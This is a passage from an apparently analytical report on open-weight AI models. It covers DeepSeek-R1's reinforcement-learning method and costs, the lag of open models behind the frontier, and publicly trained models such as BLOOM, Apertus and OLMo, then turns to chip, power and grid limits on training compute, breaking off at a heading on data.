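R1 roughly matched o1 in maths and competitive programming but did clearly worse on factual questions and code editing. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from China. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

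Guo and colleagues reported that training R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out staff, trial runs on a smaller model and, above all, the cost of V3-Base. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, 19 times as much, and that figure also left out failed experiments.

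Adding reasoning therefore took far less computing than training the underlying model. Harvard's 384 H100s could supply the 147,000 chip-hours for reasoning in about 16 days, but would need ten months to supply the roughly 2.8 million for V3. By releasing V3-Base, DeepSeek let other researchers skip the part of the work they were least able to do themselves.

### Who used the method

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), nearly a year before R1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a maths test from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. It keeps two model copies in memory instead of three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. R1's more important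 finding, published in January 2025, was that simple rewards could teach a strong base model to reason.

Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reported a small replication of this result, called TinyZero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to try out combinations and check them. The run cost less than $30, and PPO worked about as well as GRPO. DeepSeek had not released R1's training data or code, so Hugging Face started Open-R1 to recreate them.

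The method then spread to other tasks. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies GRPO to searching the web. SWE-RL, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, used it to train a model to repair software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. That was a good result for a medium-sized model, but below o1's 48.9%. Researchers were still refining the method in 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) adapts it to maths problems that a model solves with software tools, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines how question difficulty affects learning.

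People probably learned less than the number of such papers suggests. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of the gain in experiments with Qwen, which many academic papers used, therefore seems to have come from bringing out abilities that Alibaba had already trained into the model.

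### What the leading companies already knew

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. After R1 appeared, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order of the announcements supports his claim.

Other groups were also close to R1's method. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had published a method that used checkable rewards, and Moonshot described an approach similar to R1's the same month R1 came out. Without DeepSeek, outsiders would probably have had a workable method within a few months, though perhaps not a free model of the same quality.

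Closed laboratories may have borrowed details from DeepSeek, such as its ways of saving memory, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. The company that led the field was already using the central idea, so publishing it can't have helped that company much. The release mainly helped developers who were behind and researchers who wanted to study reasoning models without building one first.

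### Llama and the search for a causal effect

The closest earlier case is Meta's Llama. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public a week later. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier laboratories should have to release small versions of their models, reports that the original Llama paper had about 15,800 citations and that more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies had used models derived from Llama. The release has no comparison group, although *Position* calls it a natural experiment. Researchers might have done many of the same studies with another model, and a citation doesn't show that Llama made the work possible.

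*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) comes closer to a causal estimate. Habibi linked AI papers to their authors' activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a group the event should have affected less. For example, if language-model researchers' activity rises by 30% and other AI researchers' by 10%, the method attributes the extra 20 percentage points to the event. Habibi found that research activity among language-model researchers rose significantly after Llama's release, and that the increase in public code contributions was mainly in academia.

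Some of the increase might have happened even if Meta hadn't released Llama. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months earlier and released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama, and both gave language-model researchers in particular a reason to work harder. Habibi also measured activity, and more code doesn't necessarily lead to better models.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of an open release on progress at the frontier. Doing so would be very hard because there have been few major releases, and the leading companies all see each one at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

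### Four months behind

Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely. Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it puts the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI's method favors open models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the leading model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag rises from four months to six. The 8-point gap between open and leading models also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier gains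 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8.

Open-weight models may trail closed ones by more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject and is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

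Still, methods are spreading fast. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 arrived four months after o1-preview. Catching up also takes much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier, and its estimated training compute is roughly an eighth of Sonnet's.

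None of this shows that the frontier moved faster. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147 by the time that version of R1 came out. If open releases sped up everyone equally, the lag might not change, so we can't use its length to judge how open releases affect the leaders.

The lag also partly reflects business decisions. Habibi found that when a model's lead over the best open model was 10 points larger on a 100-point test, the model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Companies with a big lead have more to sell and more reason to keep their weights private. A government that paid for open models would not have the same commercial reason to withhold them, but it would first need a leading model.

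### Competition and free substitutes

Open releases could still affect the frontier by changing how much companies invest. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month until a free model matches it. The company earns $2.4 billion if its lead lasts a year, but only $800 million if it lasts four months, which is $200 million less than it spent. After a loss like that, it may spend less on the next model. But it may also release the next model sooner, because only a model that is ahead of the free ones earns anything.

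Not all customers switch when a free model catches up. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open models 70–90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They also claim that the open models of summer 2026, such as Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. If they are right, R1 was a weak test of whether free substitutes discourage investment, and the serious test began only recently, with these newer models.

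On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value as investors questioned how many chips AI would need. But the big technology companies later raised their capital spending. That fits the view that competition increases investment, though demand for AI was growing so fast that spending might have risen just as much without R1.

Björkegren looked for a more systematic market reaction across 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. He tracked US bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, adjusting for overlap between releases that came close together. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the rise around open releases was less certain and was not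 significant in some of his checks.

One explanation is that open models increase investment. Any firm can adapt an open model and run it on its own machines, so a release may lead many firms to borrow for computers and software, which pushes up interest rates. But investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger, and either expectation could raise yields. Björkegren points out that the results can be attributed to AI only if release dates are unrelated to other news that affects bonds. That is a demanding assumption with only 47 releases.

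Share prices would be better evidence of AI companies' incentives, but the results are too imprecise to support a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren included 2025, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases.

### Who pays for open models

Most of the money now comes from companies, and the best open models mostly come from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax publish nearly all their weights, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Meta, which led with Llama, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. OpenAI has published weights only for models much weaker than its commercial ones.

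Estimates of how much people use Chinese open-weight models vary by source. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, reported in late 2025 that these models had averaged about 13% of its traffic over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers aren't typical, because they can switch models easily and often look for low prices. The Decoder finds no broad adoption of the Chinese models in Western industry.

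Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. That is $5.2 billion a year, over one and a half times the US government's budget for non-defence AI research. Nvidia benefits because models designed for its chips keep developers buying those chips, and because training large models tests its newest hardware. Nemotron 3 Super, its first major model after it announced the plan, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's open model but lower than an Alibaba model of similar size.

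When companies are spending this much, public funding for another open-weight model may add very little. But companies can decide to keep new models closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, so public money could still secure a commitment to keep releasing them. Several governments have gone further and backed fully open models.

Publicly funded computers can also make existing open models more useful to researchers. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so an academic with eight H100s or fewer can't run the full model without compressing it, let alone train it further. At DeepSeek's assumed price, 1% of the federal AI research budget would pay for about 110 training runs the size of R1's, each starting from weights that companies have already released.

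## Models trained on public supercomputers: BLOOM, Apertus and OLMo

A few public and non-profit institutions have trained fully open models instead of relying on companies to keep releasing weights. An international collaboration trained BLOOM on a French supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss universities trained Apertus on their national supercomputer in 2025. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which relied mostly on private philanthropy until the US government began supporting its open models in 2025. None of these models has led the field, but researchers have used them for experiments they couldn't run on closed models.

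### Three projects

BLOOM began when GENCI, the agency that owns France's national research computers, gave Hugging Face and a group of language researchers in France time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. They opened the project to anyone interested and named it BigScience. More than 1,200 people registered, and they divided the work among 30 groups, according to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*. The model has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens over three and a half months, using 384 Nvidia A100s. It released the weights and code under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use, along with a log of what went wrong during training.

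BLOOM was already training when DeepMind published its Chinchilla result, which favoured smaller models trained on more text. A common rule based on that work is 20 training tokens per parameter, and BLOOM was trained on about two. The same compute could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. But BigScience had about 341 billion tokens of text in total, so it could only respond by training on 25 billion of them a second time.

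Le Scao and colleagues published the BLOOM paper in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They compared BLOOM with OPT, a model of the same size that Meta had released that May. On English reading and reasoning tests, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the models were given no example, but matched or beat it when they were given one. On several of these tests, both models did little better than guessing. In translation from English to French, BLOOM scored 34.2 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, compared with 43.8 for M2M-100, a much smaller model built only for translation.

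The Swiss project used far more compute and had a far smaller team. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) list a core team of 17, all at the two institutes, plus dozens of other contributors. The team trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code, scripts for rebuilding the training data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

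The Swiss team wanted a model that European public bodies could use without legal worries. Websites can ask automated collectors to stay away, and the team honored the requests it found in January 2025, even for pages that others had copied years earlier. It also wanted to serve more languages, so about 40% of the training text isn't in English.

Ai2 trained one copy of its first OLMo model in 2024 on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, but it has used private machines for most of its later work. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of the same size, released seven months earlier, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Like Apertus, Olmo 3 is fully open and includes intermediate checkpoints.

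In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $75 million for Ai2 to build open models for scientists through a project called OMAI. Nvidia added $77 million in technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. Ai2 released Olmo 3 only three months later, so the award can't have paid for much of that model's development.

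### A growing gap in training compute

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The network uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation takes about four more operations. This rule fits BLOOM's records well. It gives 3.9 × 10²³ operations for the training run. Dividing that by the 1,082,990 chip-hours that Le Scao and colleagues report gives 99 trillion operations a second per chip, about a third of an A100's maximum.

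The table compares the three projects with xAI's Grok 4, a leading closed model from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 384 A100s | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
| Apertus (2025) | Up to 4,096 GPUs | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
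| Olmo 3 (2025) | Up to 1,024 H100s | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430 |

Grok 4's figure includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, which the rule leaves out for the other models, so the multiples are somewhat too high. Even so, 4,096 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about 45 days to train Apertus and nearly ten years to train Grok 4. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $9 million for Apertus and $700 million for Grok 4.

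Public projects were closer to the frontier in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that spring, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6.5 times as much as BLOOM. Three years later the Swiss team used 16 times as much compute as BigScience had used for BLOOM, but the gap with the frontier still grew from 6.5-fold to about 80-fold. Proposals for much larger international consortia are partly a response to this.

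But compute explains only part of the difference in quality. DeepSeek-V3, released eight months before Apertus, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as Apertus, yet it is far better at maths and programming, so its advantage must have come from DeepSeek's methods and data. The Swiss team could have copied some of the published methods, but it had less experience with them at scale, and its data rules excluded some of the text that companies use.

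### The versions of 2026

In July 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and sound and can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Phoeniqs, a cloud company that sells access to the model, considers this the first version fit to run AI agents. But the head of deep learning at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds products with Apertus, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

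Swissinfo also reports that, on the team's own benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, maths and reasoning. Another expert at Artificialy estimated that the original Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. Epoch AI puts the lag of the best open-weight models at four months. The two-year figure is one practitioner's judgement, but it seems plausible given the gap in compute.

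Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, blames part of the weakness on openness, because a fully open project can't use some of the best data. The Swiss researchers' own experiments suggest that the effect on general knowledge is small. Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages whose owners had opted out, and found almost no difference. Performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine once they excluded the major publishers. But these were very small models, and the experiments covered only opt-outs, while companies can also buy private data or generate their own.

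Apertus has attracted users who care more about privacy and languages than about benchmarks. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents without sending them to an outside company. Swissinfo reports four million downloads, but the project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has tested the model but has not yet used it for a client.

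*Introducing Olmicro* presents Ai2's newest language models, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on 30 November 2026. Ai2 kept them small and trained them all in the same way so that researchers with modest computers can study how abilities change with size and training. They aren't meant to compete with the leading models.

### Findings that needed open data and checkpoints

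Outsiders can test what a closed model does, but they can't look at earlier stages of its training or change its data. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues used OLMo's checkpoints to test whether more pretraining is always better. They took checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and trained both to follow instructions. The one with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard tests and had apparently become harder to adapt. A leading laboratory could use this result, but it could also run the same test on its own checkpoints without telling anyone.

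The Swiss team studied how to stop a model reciting its training data. Developers normally train a model to predict every token, but the team used the Goldfish method, which leaves a few tokens out of the training score. A fixed calculation on the preceding text selects these tokens, so they are the same in every copy of a passage. The model doesn't learn to predict them, so when it starts to recite a passage it tends to go wrong at one of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put books in the training data a known number of times and found that the method still largely prevented word-for-word recall after 128 exposures. The model still performed well on ordinary tasks. Outsiders wouldn't know how often a closed model had seen a text, so they could conclude little from its failure to recite it.

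BigScience produced an unusually complete estimate of a model's carbon emissions. Electricity for BLOOM's training run accounted for 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, idle equipment for 45 and hardware manufacturing for 11. Counting only the training run would have missed more than two-thirds of the total.

Other researchers have used OLMo to find where a model's behaviour comes from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that text rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on a model's ability to reason about social situations. According to Ai2, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it. Ai2 selected these cases to promote its models, so they don't show how often such studies succeed. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of what models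 report about themselves, tests more than 20 versions of OLMo from different stages of training. A researcher with only the final weights couldn't separate the effects of those stages.

This openness has limits. A blog post, *Open and Shut*, points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of OLMo's maths text and GPT-4 for some examples of complex reasoning. Anyone can download that text, but only the companies that built Qwen and GPT-4 can trace what went into those models. Like DeepSeek, OLMo also gained some of its ability from companies' earlier work, so its efficiency partly reflects the advantage of following others.

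### Datasets, methods and languages

BigScience's most widely used work may predate BLOOM. Its volunteers wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 existing datasets, and in 2021 a BigScience team used them to train T0, a model that could follow instructions for tasks it hadn't been trained on. T0 did better than some models more than ten times its size. Google had published a very similar method about six weeks earlier, so BigScience didn't make the idea available sooner, but it did publicly release the prompts and the software for writing them. BigScience later extended the collection to 46 languages, and the company Cohere used an enlarged version for its multilingual model Aya in 2024.

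Apertus may have more to offer on training efficiency. Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the network's design and the method for updating its weights, and report that this made training 30–40% more efficient in tests with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the example where effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a gain of that size equals a one-time saving of five to six and a half weeks. That would be a very good return on a public project, but only if the leading companies lacked equivalent improvements and the gain held at hundreds of times the scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution because the combined gain from several changes was much smaller than their separate results suggested. No leading company has said that it uses the Apertus design.

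Language coverage is a clearer benefit, because companies have little reason to serve small languages. A count of languages can overstate the benefit, though. BLOOM's training text included many African languages of the Niger-Congo family, but together they supplied only 0.4 gigabytes of 1.61 terabytes, about one part in 4,000. Apertus was pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, but the examples used to teach it to answer users covered only 149. Those include Romansh, which few companies would consider worth supporting.

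### Machine time and staff

Users of a public supercomputer normally submit a job and wait their turn. Training a large model is much more disruptive, because it needs hundreds or thousands of chips at the same time for weeks. Apertus occupied up to about 40% of the more than 10,000 GPUs in Alps. The project's community lead acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about giving Apertus so much of Switzerland's public computing.

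They have a reasonable case. By Barnett's figures, the compute used for the larger Apertus model would have been enough to repeat the published FlashAttention experiments about 10,000 times, or those for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention 40 times. The Swiss team also tested its efficiency improvements on small models. If the aim is to find better training methods, many medium-sized experiments are probably a better use of a public machine than one large model. But a full-scale run tests whether a method stays stable on thousands of chips, which universities can rarely do, and it produces a model people can use.

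The final run is also only part of the computing a project needs. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that it caused about 37% of the emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and that test runs and evaluation caused the rest. If emissions roughly track machine time, BigScience used about 2.7 times the compute of its final run. Some of the additional compute went to training a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 chips, an attempt that failed because the number format couldn't represent large enough values.

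BigScience released BLOOM 14 months after starting its workshop in May 2021. The Swiss AI Initiative started in December 2023 and released Apertus 21 months later. OMAI won its award in August 2025, and Ai2 announced in 2026 that the project's first Nvidia systems were coming online. These schedules are much shorter than the lags in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data. But at the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the best models improve by about 16 points in 14 months and 25 in 21 months. A public project that aims to match today's best model will therefore be well behind the frontier even if it finishes on schedule.

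Companies value people who have learned to train models on public machines. Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang all had major roles in BLOOM, and a year later they were credited on the first model from Mistral, a French start-up that soon became Europe's best-known AI developer. Public computing may have done more for European AI by giving them this experience than by producing BLOOM. But Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind, so the company would presumably have existed anyway.

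In spring 2026, Microsoft hired Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and OLMo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that by August Farhadi was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team and building the company's own frontier models. Their experience with OLMo may now help advance the frontier, but Microsoft has less reason than Ai2 to publish what they find.

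The departures came as Ai2's main private funder turned towards applied AI and away from expensive open models. Ai2's chair said that a non-profit could hardly compete on philanthropy when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, according to 陳's Chinese-language news article *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*. The interim chief executive promised to honour the agreement with NSF and Nvidia, a five-year effort according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. Public money added little to Olmo 3 but may matter much more to its successors, because without it Ai2 might have stopped training open language models. It won't be enough to catch the leaders, since Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, about 170 times the whole OMAI budget.

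## Chips, power, data and latency as limits on training

Public institutions train models with a small fraction of the compute that companies use. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. Mertens and colleagues' data suggest that this growth has advanced frontier models more than shared improvements in methods have. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore probably slow AI progress, and a government able to prevent one might achieve more that way than through research grants.

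### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates that the largest training run physically possible in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. Training compute growing 4x a year would reach the same figure. The table shows the estimate for each limit on its own.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main difficulty |
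|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Few places can supply several gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Data centres and the grid grow slowly |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Packaging and memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | The stock of text, images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Some steps have to wait for others |

All four limits apply to a training run at once, so the tightest one sets its maximum size. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest, followed by chips. Removing the power limit would have raised the largest feasible run only to about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the central estimate for chips. If training compute grows 4x a year, that increase amounts to just over a year of growth.

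Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a revision published in September 2025, still found growth to 2030 feasible. It listed tight regulation, a change in investor mood, and shortages of chips or energy as possible causes of a slowdown. Money has since become a more serious constraint. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course for their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

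### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips. Making the processors for two million Nvidia H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of processor. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, but a new packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

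Manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. Much of the growth in production came from converting lines that had made ordinary computer memory, so demand for AI leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply more memory to larger customers such as data centres.

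Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch AI assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster, so computing power would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. It later found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

Training compute can't grow 5x a year indefinitely if the chip supply grows only 2.5x. Developers can close the gap for a while by training for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But if their use grew 5x a year, that share would double annually and reach 100% in about two years. They would run short of chips well before then, because customers' demand for running models also appears to be growing much faster than supply.

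### Electricity and the grid

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts at peak with its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which required 27 megawatts. The training run Epoch AI considers for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips (4x), 8-bit arithmetic (2x) and a longer run (3x) would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. It would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Meta's run, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

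The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so 6 GW is not much for the whole country, but it is a lot for one place. Even aluminium smelters rarely need more than 1 GW. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten years. In 2024 new power plants were waiting an average of about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) concludes that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them.

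These delays are partly local. Northern Virginia has nearly 300 data centres connected to 5 GW of power, and Epoch AI expected utilities there to reach only about 10 GW by 2030. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a commentary based on other reports, states that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. It also reports waits of four to five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom. Its claim that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections may be out of date, since that pause began in 2023.

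Cooling can also limit a site's capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had reached 1 gigawatt, satellite images suggested that it had cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Colossus 2 had grown to about 946 megawatts by November 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the largest at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)). These figures cover only the computing equipment. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, one site will reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029,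 earlier than the 2024 forecast required.

### The case that power is not the limit

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Prices support this view. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024. Building enough gas-fired generation to run it would have cost $1,500 to $4,000, and the electricity about $2,000 more. Paying for its own power stations and electricity would therefore have added only about 20% to what a company spent on chips. Epoch AI expected power to cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030, since chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. Companies could still outbid most other users of electricity at that price.

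Companies can also split a training run between sites. If data centres across the United States shared an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to go round it. Each update to the model needs two trips, so a 300-day run could make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Distance alone therefore isn't a serious obstacle. Sending the data takes longer. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one 2024-era switch would need about five seconds per update, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More switches and fibres would solve this for much less than the chips cost. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI have since outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, though they expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

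The 2024 forecast for power also seems to have been too low. It started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of about 47% a year, which gives 6.5 GW two years later. By then the worldwide total was about 30 GW, so if at least half of that was in the United States, US capacity was more than twice the forecast. But these totals are rough, and Epoch AI used a US baseline of only 5 GW in another study.

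I think chips are a more fundamental limit than power, even though power delays many individual sites. In China, abundant electricity hasn't made up for a shortage of advanced chips. After touring the country's AI centres in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American companies with access to advanced chips have usually found a way to power them.

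Lovins (2025) doubts the forecasts of electricity demand. He recalls the US coal industry's claim in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and warns that utilities could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on capacity nobody needs. That risk is greater for a government that pays for power stations than for one that only speeds up permits.

### What one gigawatt can train

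If a processor and its supporting equipment need 2 kilowatts, a 1 GW site holds 500,000 processors. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. In practice a training run might achieve 35% of that, so 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would give:

500,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The assumptions are close to what companies are building. Musk's company xAI advertised Colossus 2 as a 1 GW site with 550,000 chips of the B200's generation, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI projected that the site would match 1.1 million H100s, or two per chip, which is consistent with a B200 being a little over twice as fast as an H100.

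A site like this costs about $35 billion, judging by Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle. Spread over four years, that comes to $2.4 billion for a 100-day run. Electricity would add about $210 million at 8.7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the price data centres paid in 2024. The run would cost about $2.6 billion in total, not counting staff and failed experiments. That is nearly four-fifths of a year's federal budget for non-defence AI research.

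This run would use about seven times the compute of Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, and 540 times that of Apertus. It is also roughly three times what the 2024 forecast's growth rate implies for late 2026. Physical capacity is therefore ahead of the forecast, although no company has disclosed a run of this size and the sites are also needed for other work. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split about equally among training, experiments and running finished models.

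Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take 59 such sites. With 8-bit arithmetic and a 300-day run, about ten would be enough, and better chips could lower the number further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years as the time from the start of construction to 1 GW.

### Running out of text

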